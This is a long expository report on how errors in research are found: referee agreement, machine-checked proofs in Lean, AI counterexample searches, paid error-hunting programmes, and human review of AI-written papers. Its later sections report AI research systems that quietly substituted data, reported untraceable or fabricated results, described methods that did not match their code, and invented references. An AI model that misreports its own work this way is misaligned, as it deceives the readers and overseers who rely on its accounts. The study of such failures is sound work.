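*The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020) argues for consulting several experts because each will check a proof in a different way. It concludes that a proof is less likely to contain a substantial error with each additional expert who finds no error. The benefit would be smaller if all the experts skipped the same routine-looking steps.

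Mathematics referees agree with each other more than referees in some other fields. Geist and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Referees for one mathematics conference scored 0.78, while the average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13. As with the NeurIPS committees, though, agreement on a recommendation doesn't show that the referees found the errors.

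### Experiments with short proofs

*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) reports a study in which eight mathematicians judged short arguments in number theory while thinking aloud. Between them they read 225 assertions that they could have questioned. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and could not decide about 6. They accepted the other 77 after some thought, including 19 that they accepted only because they had tried examples.

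One of the assertions was that 3 raised to an even power, plus 1, always leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8. A participant calculated 3² + 1 = 10, saw that it fitted, and moved on. The assertion is true, but the same test would have supported the false claim that the remainder on division by 16 is always 10. (The next case, 3⁴ + 1 = 82, leaves a remainder of 2.)

The participants disagreed most about a proof, attributed to a student, that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. The student wrote n × n = 3x and immediately concluded that 3 divides n. This step is correct, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, but the student didn't mention that theorem. Five of the eight mathematicians rejected the proof, all with some reservations. They didn't know whether the student was entitled to assume the theorem.

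Larger studies also found disagreement. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave 12 mathematicians six short arguments. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three with clear mistakes, but split six to six on one that appealed to properties of the number e without saying which ones. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research mathematicians to evaluate a single argument from undergraduate calculus, and they also disagreed substantially. Those who had accepted it usually stood by their verdict after reading an objection from other mathematicians. They probably had a different standard for how much a proof may leave out, since more of them should have changed their minds if they had merely overlooked a flaw.

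Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, found that 94 mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one.

Judgements also depend on who seems to have written the proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated arguments attributed to either mathematicians or students, and the attribution affected their judgements of identical arguments. The editors in Greiffenhagen's study expected referees to read newcomers more closely than people with a good record. A referee has no such record for an AI-written proof. Referees also become suspicious when the writing suddenly turns careless, but an AI system may write a false step as smoothly as a true one.

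### Two cases that led to machine checking

In a 2014 essay, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky described how errors in his own work had escaped notice. Several groups had studied his 1993 paper in seminars and used it in their research. He discovered that the proof of a key lemma was wrong only when he lectured on the paper in 1999 and 2000, while a colleague took notes and checked every step. He could not save the lemma as stated, but he replaced it with a weaker one.

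Another theorem, which Voevodsky had published with Mikhail Kapranov, was false. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998 but could not point to the faulty step in the original proof, so it was unclear who had made the mistake. Voevodsky believed the theorem until 2013. The experience led him to advocate proofs that a computer can check.

Thomas Hales also turned to machine checking after referees could not fully certify his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal-sized balls fills more than about 74% of space. He announced the proof in 1998. It combined some 300 pages of argument with very large computer calculations. *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees, who reported after years of work that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify all of the calculations. The journal published it in 2005. By then Hales had started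 a project to rewrite the whole proof so that a computer could check it, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014.

### How a proof assistant works

*Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2019) quotes the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane's definition of a rigorous proof as one that somebody has written, or could write, as a series of inferences from the axioms of set theory, each following a stated rule. Ordinary proofs leave out many of these steps because they would otherwise be too long to read. A proof assistant is a program that helps people write out all the steps and then checks them. Hales's team used two, HOL Light and Isabelle, and mathematicians now use Lean the most.

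The student's theorem shows how Lean works. The user first states it in Lean's language:

`theorem student (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ∣ n^2) : 3 ∣ n`

In this line, n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), h names the assumption that 3 divides n², and the conclusion, after the last colon, is that 3 divides n. Every symbol has a formal definition. For example, "3 ∣ n" means that n = 3 × c for some natural number c. Most definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library that also contains many proved theorems.

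The user then supplies a proof. Lean stores it as a proof term, an expression that shows exactly how to build the conclusion from the assumptions and earlier theorems. Here a short one is enough:

`Nat.Prime.dvd_of_dvd_pow Nat.prime_three h`

The first name refers to the library theorem that if a prime divides a power of a number, it divides the number. The other two parts are what the theorem requires, a proof that 3 is prime and the assumption that 3 divides n². For harder theorems, users normally write commands such as "simplify this expression", and Lean builds the proof term.

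Finally, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each piece of the term proves what the next one needs, and that the result matches the stated conclusion. The kernel would reject the student's version because nothing in it connects n × n = 3x to the claim that 3 divides n, so the question that divided Weber's mathematicians doesn't arise.

The kernel checks a proof term in the same way whether a person, an AI model or a faulty command produced it. A reader needs to trust only the kernel, the axioms and the computer, and can reduce the risk from bugs by running a separately written checker on the same term. The reader still has to check that nobody has cheated, because Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with "sorry" or add their own axiom, which could assume the conclusion. LeanEval, a public benchmark for AI-written proofs, therefore rejects proofs that depend on additional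 axioms.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

With a machine-checked proof, people can skip the proof but still have to read the statement and its definitions. In Hales's case these are short. The balls have radius 1, so their centres are at least 2 apart. For any such arrangement there must be a constant c so that, for every r of at least 1, the number of centres within distance r of a fixed point is at most

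πr³/√18 + cr²

The first term corresponds to filling 74% of space, and the second allows for balls near the edge of the region. A mathematician can compare this with Kepler's conjecture in minutes.

However, a statement can look right and mean something else. Suppose someone wants to prove the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. They write in Lean that for every natural number N there are two different primes p and q, both larger than N, with

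(p − q)² ≤ 4

In ordinary mathematics, this statement is equivalent to the twin prime conjecture. But natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines subtraction on them to give 0 when the true answer is negative. For N = 100, for example, one can choose p = 101 and q = 113. Lean calculates 101 − 113 as 0, and 0² is less than 4. The statement then follows from the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the proof would not establish the twin prime conjecture.

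Experts often make mistakes of this general kind. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 recent papers into Lean by hand, without their proofs. They carefully reviewed each translation and then had AI models audit them. The audits revealed mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations (22%). In 7 other papers, the published theorem was false as written because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem gave a bound that included the logarithm of a quantity, and the bound fails when that quantity is 1 because the logarithm is then 0.

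The error rate might be higher for harder material, since the team began with the theorems that were easiest to state. It did not attempt any of the 74 papers it had rated hardest, because Mathlib still lacks many of the definitions they need. Another collection of formal statements, FormalConjectures, had 3,604 entries by October 2026 and had received 511 corrections.

People have had more success with the proofs. Within seven weeks of the release of the 50 statements, users of AI systems had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of them. Mathematicians had already proved these theorems, and some users may have had the papers to guide them. Even so, stating a theorem correctly may now be a bigger obstacle than proving it formally.

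Browning and colleagues asked the AI auditors to test special cases and to look for easy proofs or disproofs. If a famously hard theorem has a very short proof, someone has probably stated it wrongly. This test would quickly expose the error in the twin prime example. It is less useful when the wrong statement is about as hard to prove as the right one.

### Searching recent papers for false theorems

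Few mathematicians formalise their papers, so most published theorems still depend on human checking. A study from October 2026 gives an idea of how many are false. Tim Gehrunger and his colleagues gave arXiv papers to the AI model GPT-6.1 Sol, which picked out the main theorems and looked for counterexamples (*AI reviews are the new normal*, Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The team had each counterexample verified and graded by severity.

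| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Gap in the wording, but clear intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row covers 39 papers in the first group and 2 in the second. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of finding so few in the second group would have been only about 1%, so the drop is probably real.

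Gehrunger offers two explanations. He thinks it likely that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, as colleagues have told him they do, in which case the papers have become more reliable. But more than a quarter of the papers posted in those two months acknowledged some use of AI, and a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument, so some errors may have become harder to find. Minor errors also fell by about half, which fits both explanations. Researchers could distinguish between them by planting the same errors in proofs written by people and by AI.

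The search also can't find every serious flaw. A theorem with a wrong proof may still be true, in which case no counterexample exists, and some false theorems have counterexamples that are very hard to construct. The share of papers with a badly flawed proof could therefore be well above 6%.

Authors often don't write exactly what they mean, as in the second row of the table. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested language models on published conjectures, found the same problem. Some of the models' counterexamples were so simple that the conjectures' authors had probably meant to exclude them. In one case, the model gave a graph with a single point and no connections, which it labelled a "literal counterexample". A human referee would normally understand what the authors intended, but a proof assistant checks only what they wrote.

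### Machine-checked results from AI

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Lean has checked. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Sophie Huiberts, 2026) describes the result. The conjecture concerns polyhedra, which are shapes with flat faces, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. It held that one can get from any corner to any other along fairly few edges, fewer than a fixed polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces. A mathematician can accept the disproof without following its argument, but does have to confirm that the formal definitions of a polyhedron, a path and a polynomial bound are the usual ones.

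OpenAI had taken a similar approach in the summer. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the company's researchers used the model to find the results and prepare manuscripts, and the model then formalised the arguments. Machine checking also makes it practical to test AI on problems whose answers nobody knows. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems to settle in Lean, so nobody had to referee the failed attempts. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems.

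*K2-Horizon* (2026) points out that most AI-written mathematics is not machine-checked. Also, much of a typical paper is prose that explains or motivates the results, and a proof assistant can't check whether that prose exaggerates them.

The same method works for software. The user states a property that a program should have, and the proof assistant checks a proof that the program has it. Writing such proofs used to take enormous effort, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it had found. For these properties, a proof is much stronger evidence than code review, in which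 even prompted reviewers missed nearly half of the planted flaws.

A proof guarantees only the exact properties it establishes, however. For a library used with RISC-V computer chips, the proofs show that certain test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. They don't cover larger inputs or programs that run several tasks at once, and a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

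### What safety researchers could state formally

Some AI safety research consists of theorems, for example about when a system has an incentive to avoid being switched off. Researchers could formalise these like other mathematics. Reviewers would still have to judge whether the definition of "incentive" captures anything that matters in real systems, which is often the most debatable part of such a paper.

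Researchers could also prove that the code behind an experiment has certain properties, such as that a scoring program implements the formula in the paper exactly, or that a data pipeline keeps every test question out of the training data. Such proofs would rule out some of the coding errors that replicators found in economics papers. But for the second proof, someone has to define when two questions count as the same. If the definition requires identical wording, the training data could include close paraphrases of test questions and the proof would still hold.

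One can also make formal statements about a trained neural network. For an image classifier, the statement might be that changing each pixel by no more than a certain amount never changes the answer. A proof would establish this for infinitely many images, which no amount of testing could do. It would not cover an attacker who rotates the image or puts a sticker on the object. For a language model, even writing the statement is harder. "The model never deceives its users" would need a formal definition of deception that covers every possible conversation, and nobody has a satisfactory one.

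Most safety findings are empirical, such as a claim that a new training method halves the rate at which a model lies. A proof assistant could check the calculation of that rate from the recorded answers, but not whether the researchers really collected those answers, whether the test questions resemble real use, or whether the answers marked as lies were lies.

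## Error bounties and dedicated auditors

Most referees are unpaid and gain nothing by finding an error. A few schemes pay people to look for mistakes, and the reward often depends on what they find. The idea comes from software companies, which offer "bug bounties" to outsiders who report security flaws.

The computer scientist Donald Knuth ran one of the earliest error bounty schemes. He offered $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books. For bugs in TeX, his typesetting program, he started at the same sum and doubled it every year until it reached $327.68. A rising reward makes sense because the bugs that remain are usually harder to find. Many winners framed their cheques instead of cashing them, so the money was probably not the main attraction. The psychologist Ruben Arslan later offered bounties for errors in his own work. His *Bug Bounty Program* mentions Knuth's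 scheme as a similar one and caps some payouts at one beer.

In 2020 Nicholas Coles, Daniël Lakens and colleagues paid the five members of a "red team", a group whose job is to attack a piece of work, $200 each to criticise a psychology manuscript before publication. They also gave $100 to charity for each problem that Arslan, the neutral judge, considered critical. Because the bonus went to charity, the critics had little to gain from exaggerating a small problem.

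### How the ERROR programme works

Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, argues that science relies too much on people finding errors by accident. His example in Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* is an influential 2010 economics paper on national debt. Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to replicate it for a class assignment and found that a key calculation included only 15 of the 20 intended countries. The paper's authors admitted the error but stood by their overall conclusion.

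In February 2024 Elson, Arslan and Ian Hussey launched ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research). The team looks mainly for psychology papers that have appeared in respected journals since 2015 and still attract citations. It asks each paper's authors for permission to review it, partly because only they can supply the data and code. If they agree, the team hires a reviewer to look for faulty code, mismatches between code and text, unsupported conclusions and inaccurate citations.

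| Recipient | Payment (Swiss francs) | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Up to 1,000 | Checks the paper |
| Reviewer | A bonus, up to a maximum of 2,500 | Finds errors, with more for severe ones |
| Authors | 250 | Answer questions and provide data |
| Authors | Another 250 | The reviewer finds only minor errors or none |

Reviewers therefore earn more, and authors less, if an error counts as severe. Because of this, neither side can have the final say. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the programme itself decides how severe the errors are.

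Authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. One of the project's leaders explained these rules to readers of *The ERROR project* (Gelman, 2025) after a reader asked whether authors might plant mistakes for a friend to find and split the money. Such a fraud would also pay badly, because the authors would have to wait years for the paper to become highly cited, then damage their reputations for a share of a few thousand francs.

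### What ERROR's reviewers have found

ERROR has published at least six reports, and one of them identified an error that undermined a core conclusion of the paper it reviewed, Hehman and colleagues (2018). The paper linked the racial biases of white residents to police killings of Black people across regions of the United States. To adjust for the size of the Black population, the researchers in effect subtracted the Black share of the population from the Black share of the people killed, and this adjustment was the error.

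An example shows why this doesn't work. Suppose that police everywhere are twice as likely to kill a Black resident as any other resident. Where 10% of residents are Black, about 18% of the people killed will be Black, a difference of 8 percentage points. Where 40% are Black, about 57% of the people killed will be, a difference of 17 points. The difference doubles even though police behave the same way in both places. Anything that varies with the size of the Black population, such as white residents' scores on a test of bias, could then seem to predict killings.

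*Error report for* Hehman et al. (2018) found that, with a better adjustment, the link between racial prejudice and killings was no longer statistically significant. The link between killings and a stereotype associating Black people with weapons remained. The programme called this a major error and recommended a correction. That grade is debatable, since half of the finding survived, but the paper's authors publicly accepted the report.

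Other reviewers found less serious problems. *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* concerns a study of people's moods during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers wrote that they had corrected for running many statistical tests, but they had done so only in the supplement. After correction, 11 of the 42 significant results in the article were no longer significant, although the main conclusions held. The programme rated these errors moderate. *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)* lists only minor errors, but the reviewer had to repair the analysis code before it would reproduce the main results.

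Researchers can protect their conclusions from errors they don't notice by also testing their models on a separate sample. A study that used machine learning to predict whom people would desire romantically did this. The reviewer thought some of its accuracy estimates were too optimistic, but the results from the separate sample supported the same conclusions (*Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*).

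Even a paid reviewer with full access misses things. In the programme's first review, Russell Poldrack checked a paper by Jan Wessel that included a survey of earlier studies. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that Poldrack rechecked 10% of those studies and found, among other minor errors, some values that Wessel had copied incorrectly. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies, and they found more mistakes but also introduced new ones. He later used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data.

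### Willing authors and scarce reviewers

Six papers, one of them with a major error, are too few to say much about psychology, and the sample isn't random. Wessel had been at college with Elson and helped choose which of his own papers to submit. By August 2024, authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of 134 selected papers. People who doubt their own work, or have lost their data, are presumably less likely to agree, so serious errors could well be more common in the papers whose authors refused or never replied.

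Reviewers have also been hard to find. Hussey says they may need more technical knowledge than the authors, because they have to know which errors are likely. Many people with that knowledge are doctoral students or postdocs, who might harm their careers by criticising an established researcher. In 2023, Hussey began teaching a master's course on error detection to increase the supply of reviewers.

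ERROR plans to publish about 100 reviews by January 2028. By July 2025, more than a third of the way through the programme, it had published four. Science (2026) reported in April that cash had not been enough to get scientists to spot errors, and that ERROR was now also promising them a publication. The base fee of 1,000 francs, about $1,150, equals about 35 hours' pay for a postdoc on $58,000 a year. But a researcher's career depends far more on publications than on a one-off fee, which may be why ERROR added the promise of a publication.

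### Audits without permission

Auditors don't need the authors' consent if they work only from published material. Matthew Jané and Kutenda Mvududu founded Audit Clinical Evidence to audit medical trials this way. *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials* (Jané and Mvududu, 2026) explains that the auditors rerun statistical tests from the reported numbers, apply checks such as GRIM and GRIMMER, and use software to look for copied images. They also compare each article with trial registrations, ethics documents and related publications. They send their reports to the journal and publish them along with any correspondence. Jané and Mvududu describe no bounties and don't mention who funds the project.

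Their first audit examined three articles about exercise as a treatment for depression in people with heart failure. The articles appear to describe overlapping parts of the same trial, but they give three different ethics approval numbers and don't cite one another. Seven of the nine pairs of means and standard deviations for the main outcome were impossible. The reported benefit was about three standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average patient who exercised would have been less depressed than 99.9% of those who didn't.

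The second audit concerned a small trial of resistance training whose standard errors were mislabelled as standard deviations. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. If a treatment lowers depression by 2 points and the standard deviation is 4, the effect is 2/4 = 0.5. In a group of 16, the standard error is 4/√16 = 1, and anyone who mistakes it for the standard deviation will calculate an effect of 2/1 = 2, four times too large. Of 24 meta-analyses that reported an effect for the trial, 19 gave an inflated value.

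By the project's own count, the two audits found 139 "research integrity violations", and 26 clinical guidelines had cited the trials. Both numbers can overstate the harm. The audits covered four articles, an average of about 35 violations each, and the project's classification has a category for minor issues. A guideline may cite a trial without basing any advice on it. The 19 inflated effects are better evidence of harm because they show exactly what went wrong in later research.

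Unlike ERROR, these auditors don't need willing authors, but they can't find errors that leave no trace in the published article. They also didn't choose the trials at random, so their results don't show how common errors are.

### Duplicate and worthless reports

ERROR hires one reviewer per paper. Software projects more often let anyone submit a report, which brings in more searchers but means someone has to sort through the submissions. Core Rule Set, a free set of rules that protects websites from attack, ran a bounty that drew 175 reports. According to its *What we learnt from our bug bounty program* (2023), the organisers identified almost a dozen ways to bypass part of the protection, or about one for every 16 reports. They found it easy to judge one report but hard to go through all 175 without missing an important detail.

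The people who sort the reports may have no special training. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024), in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers...*, studied maintainers of open-source software who received reports through huntr, a platform that pays people who find security bugs. Such maintainers often lack a background in security.

Bounties usually go only to the first person to report a flaw, as Knuth's did. This keeps costs down, but it discourages people from reporting obvious errors that someone else has probably reported already. Without those duplicate reports, the recapture method will overestimate how many errors remain.

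AI has made worthless reports much cheaper to produce. The volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complained throughout 2025 about AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and closed their bounty in early 2026. The incentive is simple to work out. If a valid report earns R and costs c to prepare, it is worth sending whenever its chance of being valid is above

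c / R

Suppose the reward is $500. When a report takes $200 worth of work, people will send it only if it has at least a 40% chance of being valid. If an AI model can write one for $1, a 0.2% chance is enough, and the organisers might have to read 500 reports to find a real flaw. They could ask for a deposit D that senders lose if the report is wrong. The threshold then becomes

(c + D) / (R + D)

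With a $50 deposit, this is 51/550, or about 9%. (These figures are invented.) A deposit might also put off honest people who can't afford to lose it or don't trust the organisers' judgement. More capable AI models will report more real errors, but someone still has to verify each one.

### The cost of finding a serious error

ERROR's budget is 250,000 francs for 100 reviews, or 2,500 francs each. If one paper in six contains a major error, the programme will spend 15,000 francs, about $17,000, for each one it finds. That rate comes from only six papers, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 64%, and the cost per major error from about 4,000 to 600,000 francs. The cost will also be higher if the programme spends its whole budget on fewer than 100 reviews.

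Ordinary refereeing looks much cheaper. Six hours of a postdoc's time costs about $200 at the salary above. If 30% of manuscripts have a serious flaw and a referee catches 30% of those, as in the earlier invented example, nine reviews in every 100 catch one, which works out to about $2,200 per flawed manuscript caught. But ERROR's reviewers look for errors that referees have already missed, and often need the data to find them. The economics replication teams are a closer comparison. They spent 13 days per paper and found coding errors in about a quarter of papers, or one flawed paper every 52 days. At the same salary, that is about $14,000 per flawed paper, although some of the errors did not affect the conclusions.

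None of these estimates includes the cost of running a scheme. A policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists recommends at least $1 million for a bounty programme plus at least one full-time employee to administer it.

Whether the money is well spent depends on how much undetected errors cost, including grants for later research that builds on them. Elson, Hussey and colleagues write in *ERЯOR* that they still hope to estimate the ratio of benefits to costs. A single follow-up study could easily cost more than 15,000 francs, so ERROR might pay for itself by preventing a few studies that build on errors.

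That would require people to stop relying on the flawed papers, but they often don't. ERROR (2025) shared a summary by researchers who had reported serious concerns about 172 clinical trials to journals in 2019. More than five years later, the journals had retracted only 22. They had not retracted 135 others, which systematic reviews, clinical guidelines and consensus statements had cited 1,989 times.

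## How human reviewers have judged AI-generated papers

People wrote most of the papers in the studies described so far. Reports about AI-written papers often confuse whether reviewers can tell that AI wrote a paper with whether they can find what is wrong with it. Finding errors is more important for checking research, because a reviewer can recognise an AI's style without finding any errors, and a fatal error matters no matter who made it.

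### Recognising an AI author

Sharma (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as Author*, summarises a test by Öztürk and colleagues of whether reviewers can recognise an AI-generated paper. In late 2024 they had GPT-4o invent data on nearly 1,000 patients whose hearts had stopped outside hospital, analyse the data and write a paper of about 1,500 words. Fourteen experienced journal reviewers then assessed the paper. They knew that AI might have written it, but 11 (79%) did not recognise it as AI-generated. The three who did mentioned template-like phrases, repetition, a superficial discussion and unusual formatting of the statistics.

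With only 14 reviewers, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 95%. The test also included no human-written paper, so it can't show whether the other three reviewers could tell the difference or would have suspected any paper. Newer models may not leave the same signs.

Of the 14 reviewers, six recommended rejecting the paper, four asked for major revisions and four would have accepted it after minor ones. The study's patients were invented, but the eight reviewers who did not recommend rejection may have had no way to discover this from the manuscript, since results calculated from a full set of invented data can pass every consistency check.

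### A workshop paper by the AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners, generates research ideas, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' permission. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team then withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team had picked the three papers from a larger number of outputs, so the result is weak evidence of the quality of the system's typical work.

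The team's own check of the accepted paper is more informative. The paper tested whether a change to the training method helps neural networks handle new combinations of familiar elements, and reported that it did not. *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) reports that the team examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. A network can answer repeated questions from memory, so its score may not show how well it handles new combinations. Neither of the two reviews the team published mentions the overlap.

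Reviewers would have needed the code to find that problem, but other errors were visible in the paper. One figure contradicted the text by showing one type of network clearly outperforming another, and the caption of a second figure misinterpreted the results. The two published reviews mention neither error. The paper was also unclear about which of the network's internal values the new method acted on. It acted on the numbers representing each input symbol, but the team worried that readers would assume it acted on the hidden states, which the network computes as it reads a sequence. One reviewer made this mistake when describing the method and gave the paper a 7. The other reviewer's confidence rating meant that they had quite likely not understood central parts of the paper.

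This is only one paper, at a workshop for preliminary work, and the third reviewer's comments are not public.

### The FARS reviews

The largest human review of AI-written papers examined papers by FARS, a system built by the company Analemma. In its first public run, FARS wrote 166 papers about AI in 417 hours, for roughly $1,120 each. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026, *FARS*) kept all of them, including weak papers and negative results. The developers suggested nine topics but let the system choose others. Of the topics it added, AI safety and alignment had the most papers, with 13.

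The team selected 88 reviewers from 583 volunteers. Most were doctoral students, all had reviewed before, and 55 submitted at least one review. They picked papers in their own areas, with at most three reviewers per paper, and wrote 282 valid reviews of 140 papers in March and April 2026. They knew that AI had written everything they reviewed. They also had each paper's code, experiment logs and raw output, and the instructions required them to check the paper's claims against these files, looking for eight kinds of problem.

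Human reviewers gave the papers an average rating of 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means acceptable for a conference, and nobody gave more than 6. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer. The other two were among the 95 papers with two or three reviewers. The most common complaint, in 93% of reviews, was about the experiments, which often covered too few datasets or situations to support the paper's claim. An AI reviewer that the team ran on the papers gave a higher average rating of 5.00.

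Reviewers formally reported an integrity violation, such as a made-up result, in 47 reviews covering 39 of the 140 papers. Many more reviews described similar problems without calling them violations. The table is based on an AI model's sorting of the reviewers' comments, and its last column is inferred from the study's definitions.

| Problem | Reviews describing it | Of these, reported a violation | What a reviewer needs to find it |
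|---|---|---|---|
| Biased experimental design | 64 | 22 | Often the code or logs |
| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 | The paper |
| Vague or overconfident writing | 31 | 4 | The paper |
| Methods that don't exist or don't match the code | 22 | 20 | Usually the code |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 | The logs and output |
| Fabricated or misused references | 16 | 13 | A literature search |
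| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 | The paper |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 | A literature search |

Between 22 and 43 of the 282 reviews (8% to 15%) described a mismatched method or an untraceable result. The count is a range because some reviews may have described both. For example, a paper might describe one model when the code ran another, or report a number that appears nowhere in the logs. Someone who read only the paper would probably have missed most of these problems.

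The study can't show how much the files helped, because no group of reviewers worked from the papers alone. It also can't show how many problems the reviewers missed. Tang and colleagues write that the gravest failures were "reliably caught", but their evidence is that reviewers who described such a failure usually reported it as a violation. This evidence doesn't cover failures that no reviewer noticed.

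There are signs that reviewers missed some violations. If every reviewer of the 39 papers had reported one, and these papers had the average number of reviews, there would have been about 79 reports instead of 47. Some of the gap could be due to disagreement about what counts as a violation. One paper received ratings of 6, 6 and 4, and only one of its reviews raised concerns about the files. Reviewers were not always attentive either, since one of the 284 reviews originally submitted was about a paper that FARS hadn't written.

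Reviewers reported violations in 43.5% of the reviews with a rating of 0 and in only 2% of those with a rating of 6. Tang and colleagues conclude that violations are concentrated in the weakest papers. But a reviewer who finds a fabricated result will give a low rating, and one who likes a paper may search its files less thoroughly, so papers with good ratings could contain more violations than these figures suggest. The reviewers were also not fully independent, because two of those named co-wrote the study. Reviewers reported using a language model in about three quarters of the reviews, mainly to polish or summarise text.

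### Comparing AI-written papers with their experiments

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether AI-written papers accurately describe the experiments behind them. They invented a new task so that no model could have seen it before. In this task, a program decides whether a sequence of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. They secretly made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so a program that learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80% or 70%.

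In 4 of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the data it was given or generated its own, then reported scores between 97% and 100%. The finished paper sometimes did not mention this. Another system, Agent Laboratory, did the same in 2 of 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it. Readers of the papers that left this out would have had no reason to think that the high scores came from different data.

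Luo and colleagues also measured how much the files help an auditor. They assembled 800 test cases, half of them with one of four flaws, such as using test data for training or choosing which experiment to report by its test score. An AI model judged each case twice:

| | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Flawed cases detected | 47% | 78% |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |

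Luo and colleagues tested an AI auditor, not human reviewers. It did no better than chance when given only the paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports a newer version of the comparison, in which 53.7% of verdicts were correct with only the paper and 81.5% with the code and logs as well. The researchers had planted some of the flaws in the code and logs, so the papers may have contained no trace of them. This makes the paper-only accuracy lower than it would be for a more typical mix of errors. But a human expert reading only the paper can't see a hidden change of dataset either.

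Other evidence suggests such mismatches are common, at least for earlier systems. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites a 2025 evaluation by Beel and colleagues in which five of twelve AI-run experiments failed, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

### Fabricated references

References are a natural test of reviewers' attention, because anyone can search for a title in about a minute. GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 and found 100 references to nonexistent works across 53 papers. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. They were instructed to flag such references, according to a statement from the NeurIPS board in Goldman (2026), *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. GPTZero used the results to promote its reference checker, as The Decoder's *Over 100 fake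 citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* points out, but its staff also checked every flagged reference by hand.

In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the 100 references as completely invented and 27 as mixing real and false details. Four others linked to a real but different paper. Ansari argues that fake references get past reviewers by looking plausible, which may be true of many. But one listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe" and another began with "Firstname Lastname", and the simplest explanation for those is that nobody read the reference list.

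GPTZero's scan covered only accepted papers, so it can't show how many fake references reviewers caught in papers they rejected. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, came closer to measuring a detection rate. They compared 2,241 biology preprints that had suspicious references with the versions journals later published, and estimated that 85% of the fake references remained. Reviewers, editors and authors together had removed only about 15%, half the rate at which the *BMJ* referees found major errors. This comparison also leaves out rejected papers, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

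This lack of checking predates AI. Earlier reviews found errors in about a quarter of the references in medical journals, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). But AI has made entirely fake references much more common. Topaz and colleagues' audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, is the source of the roughly tenfold rise since 2023 mentioned earlier. The audit found 4,046 fake references in 2,810 papers, with a precision of 91%.

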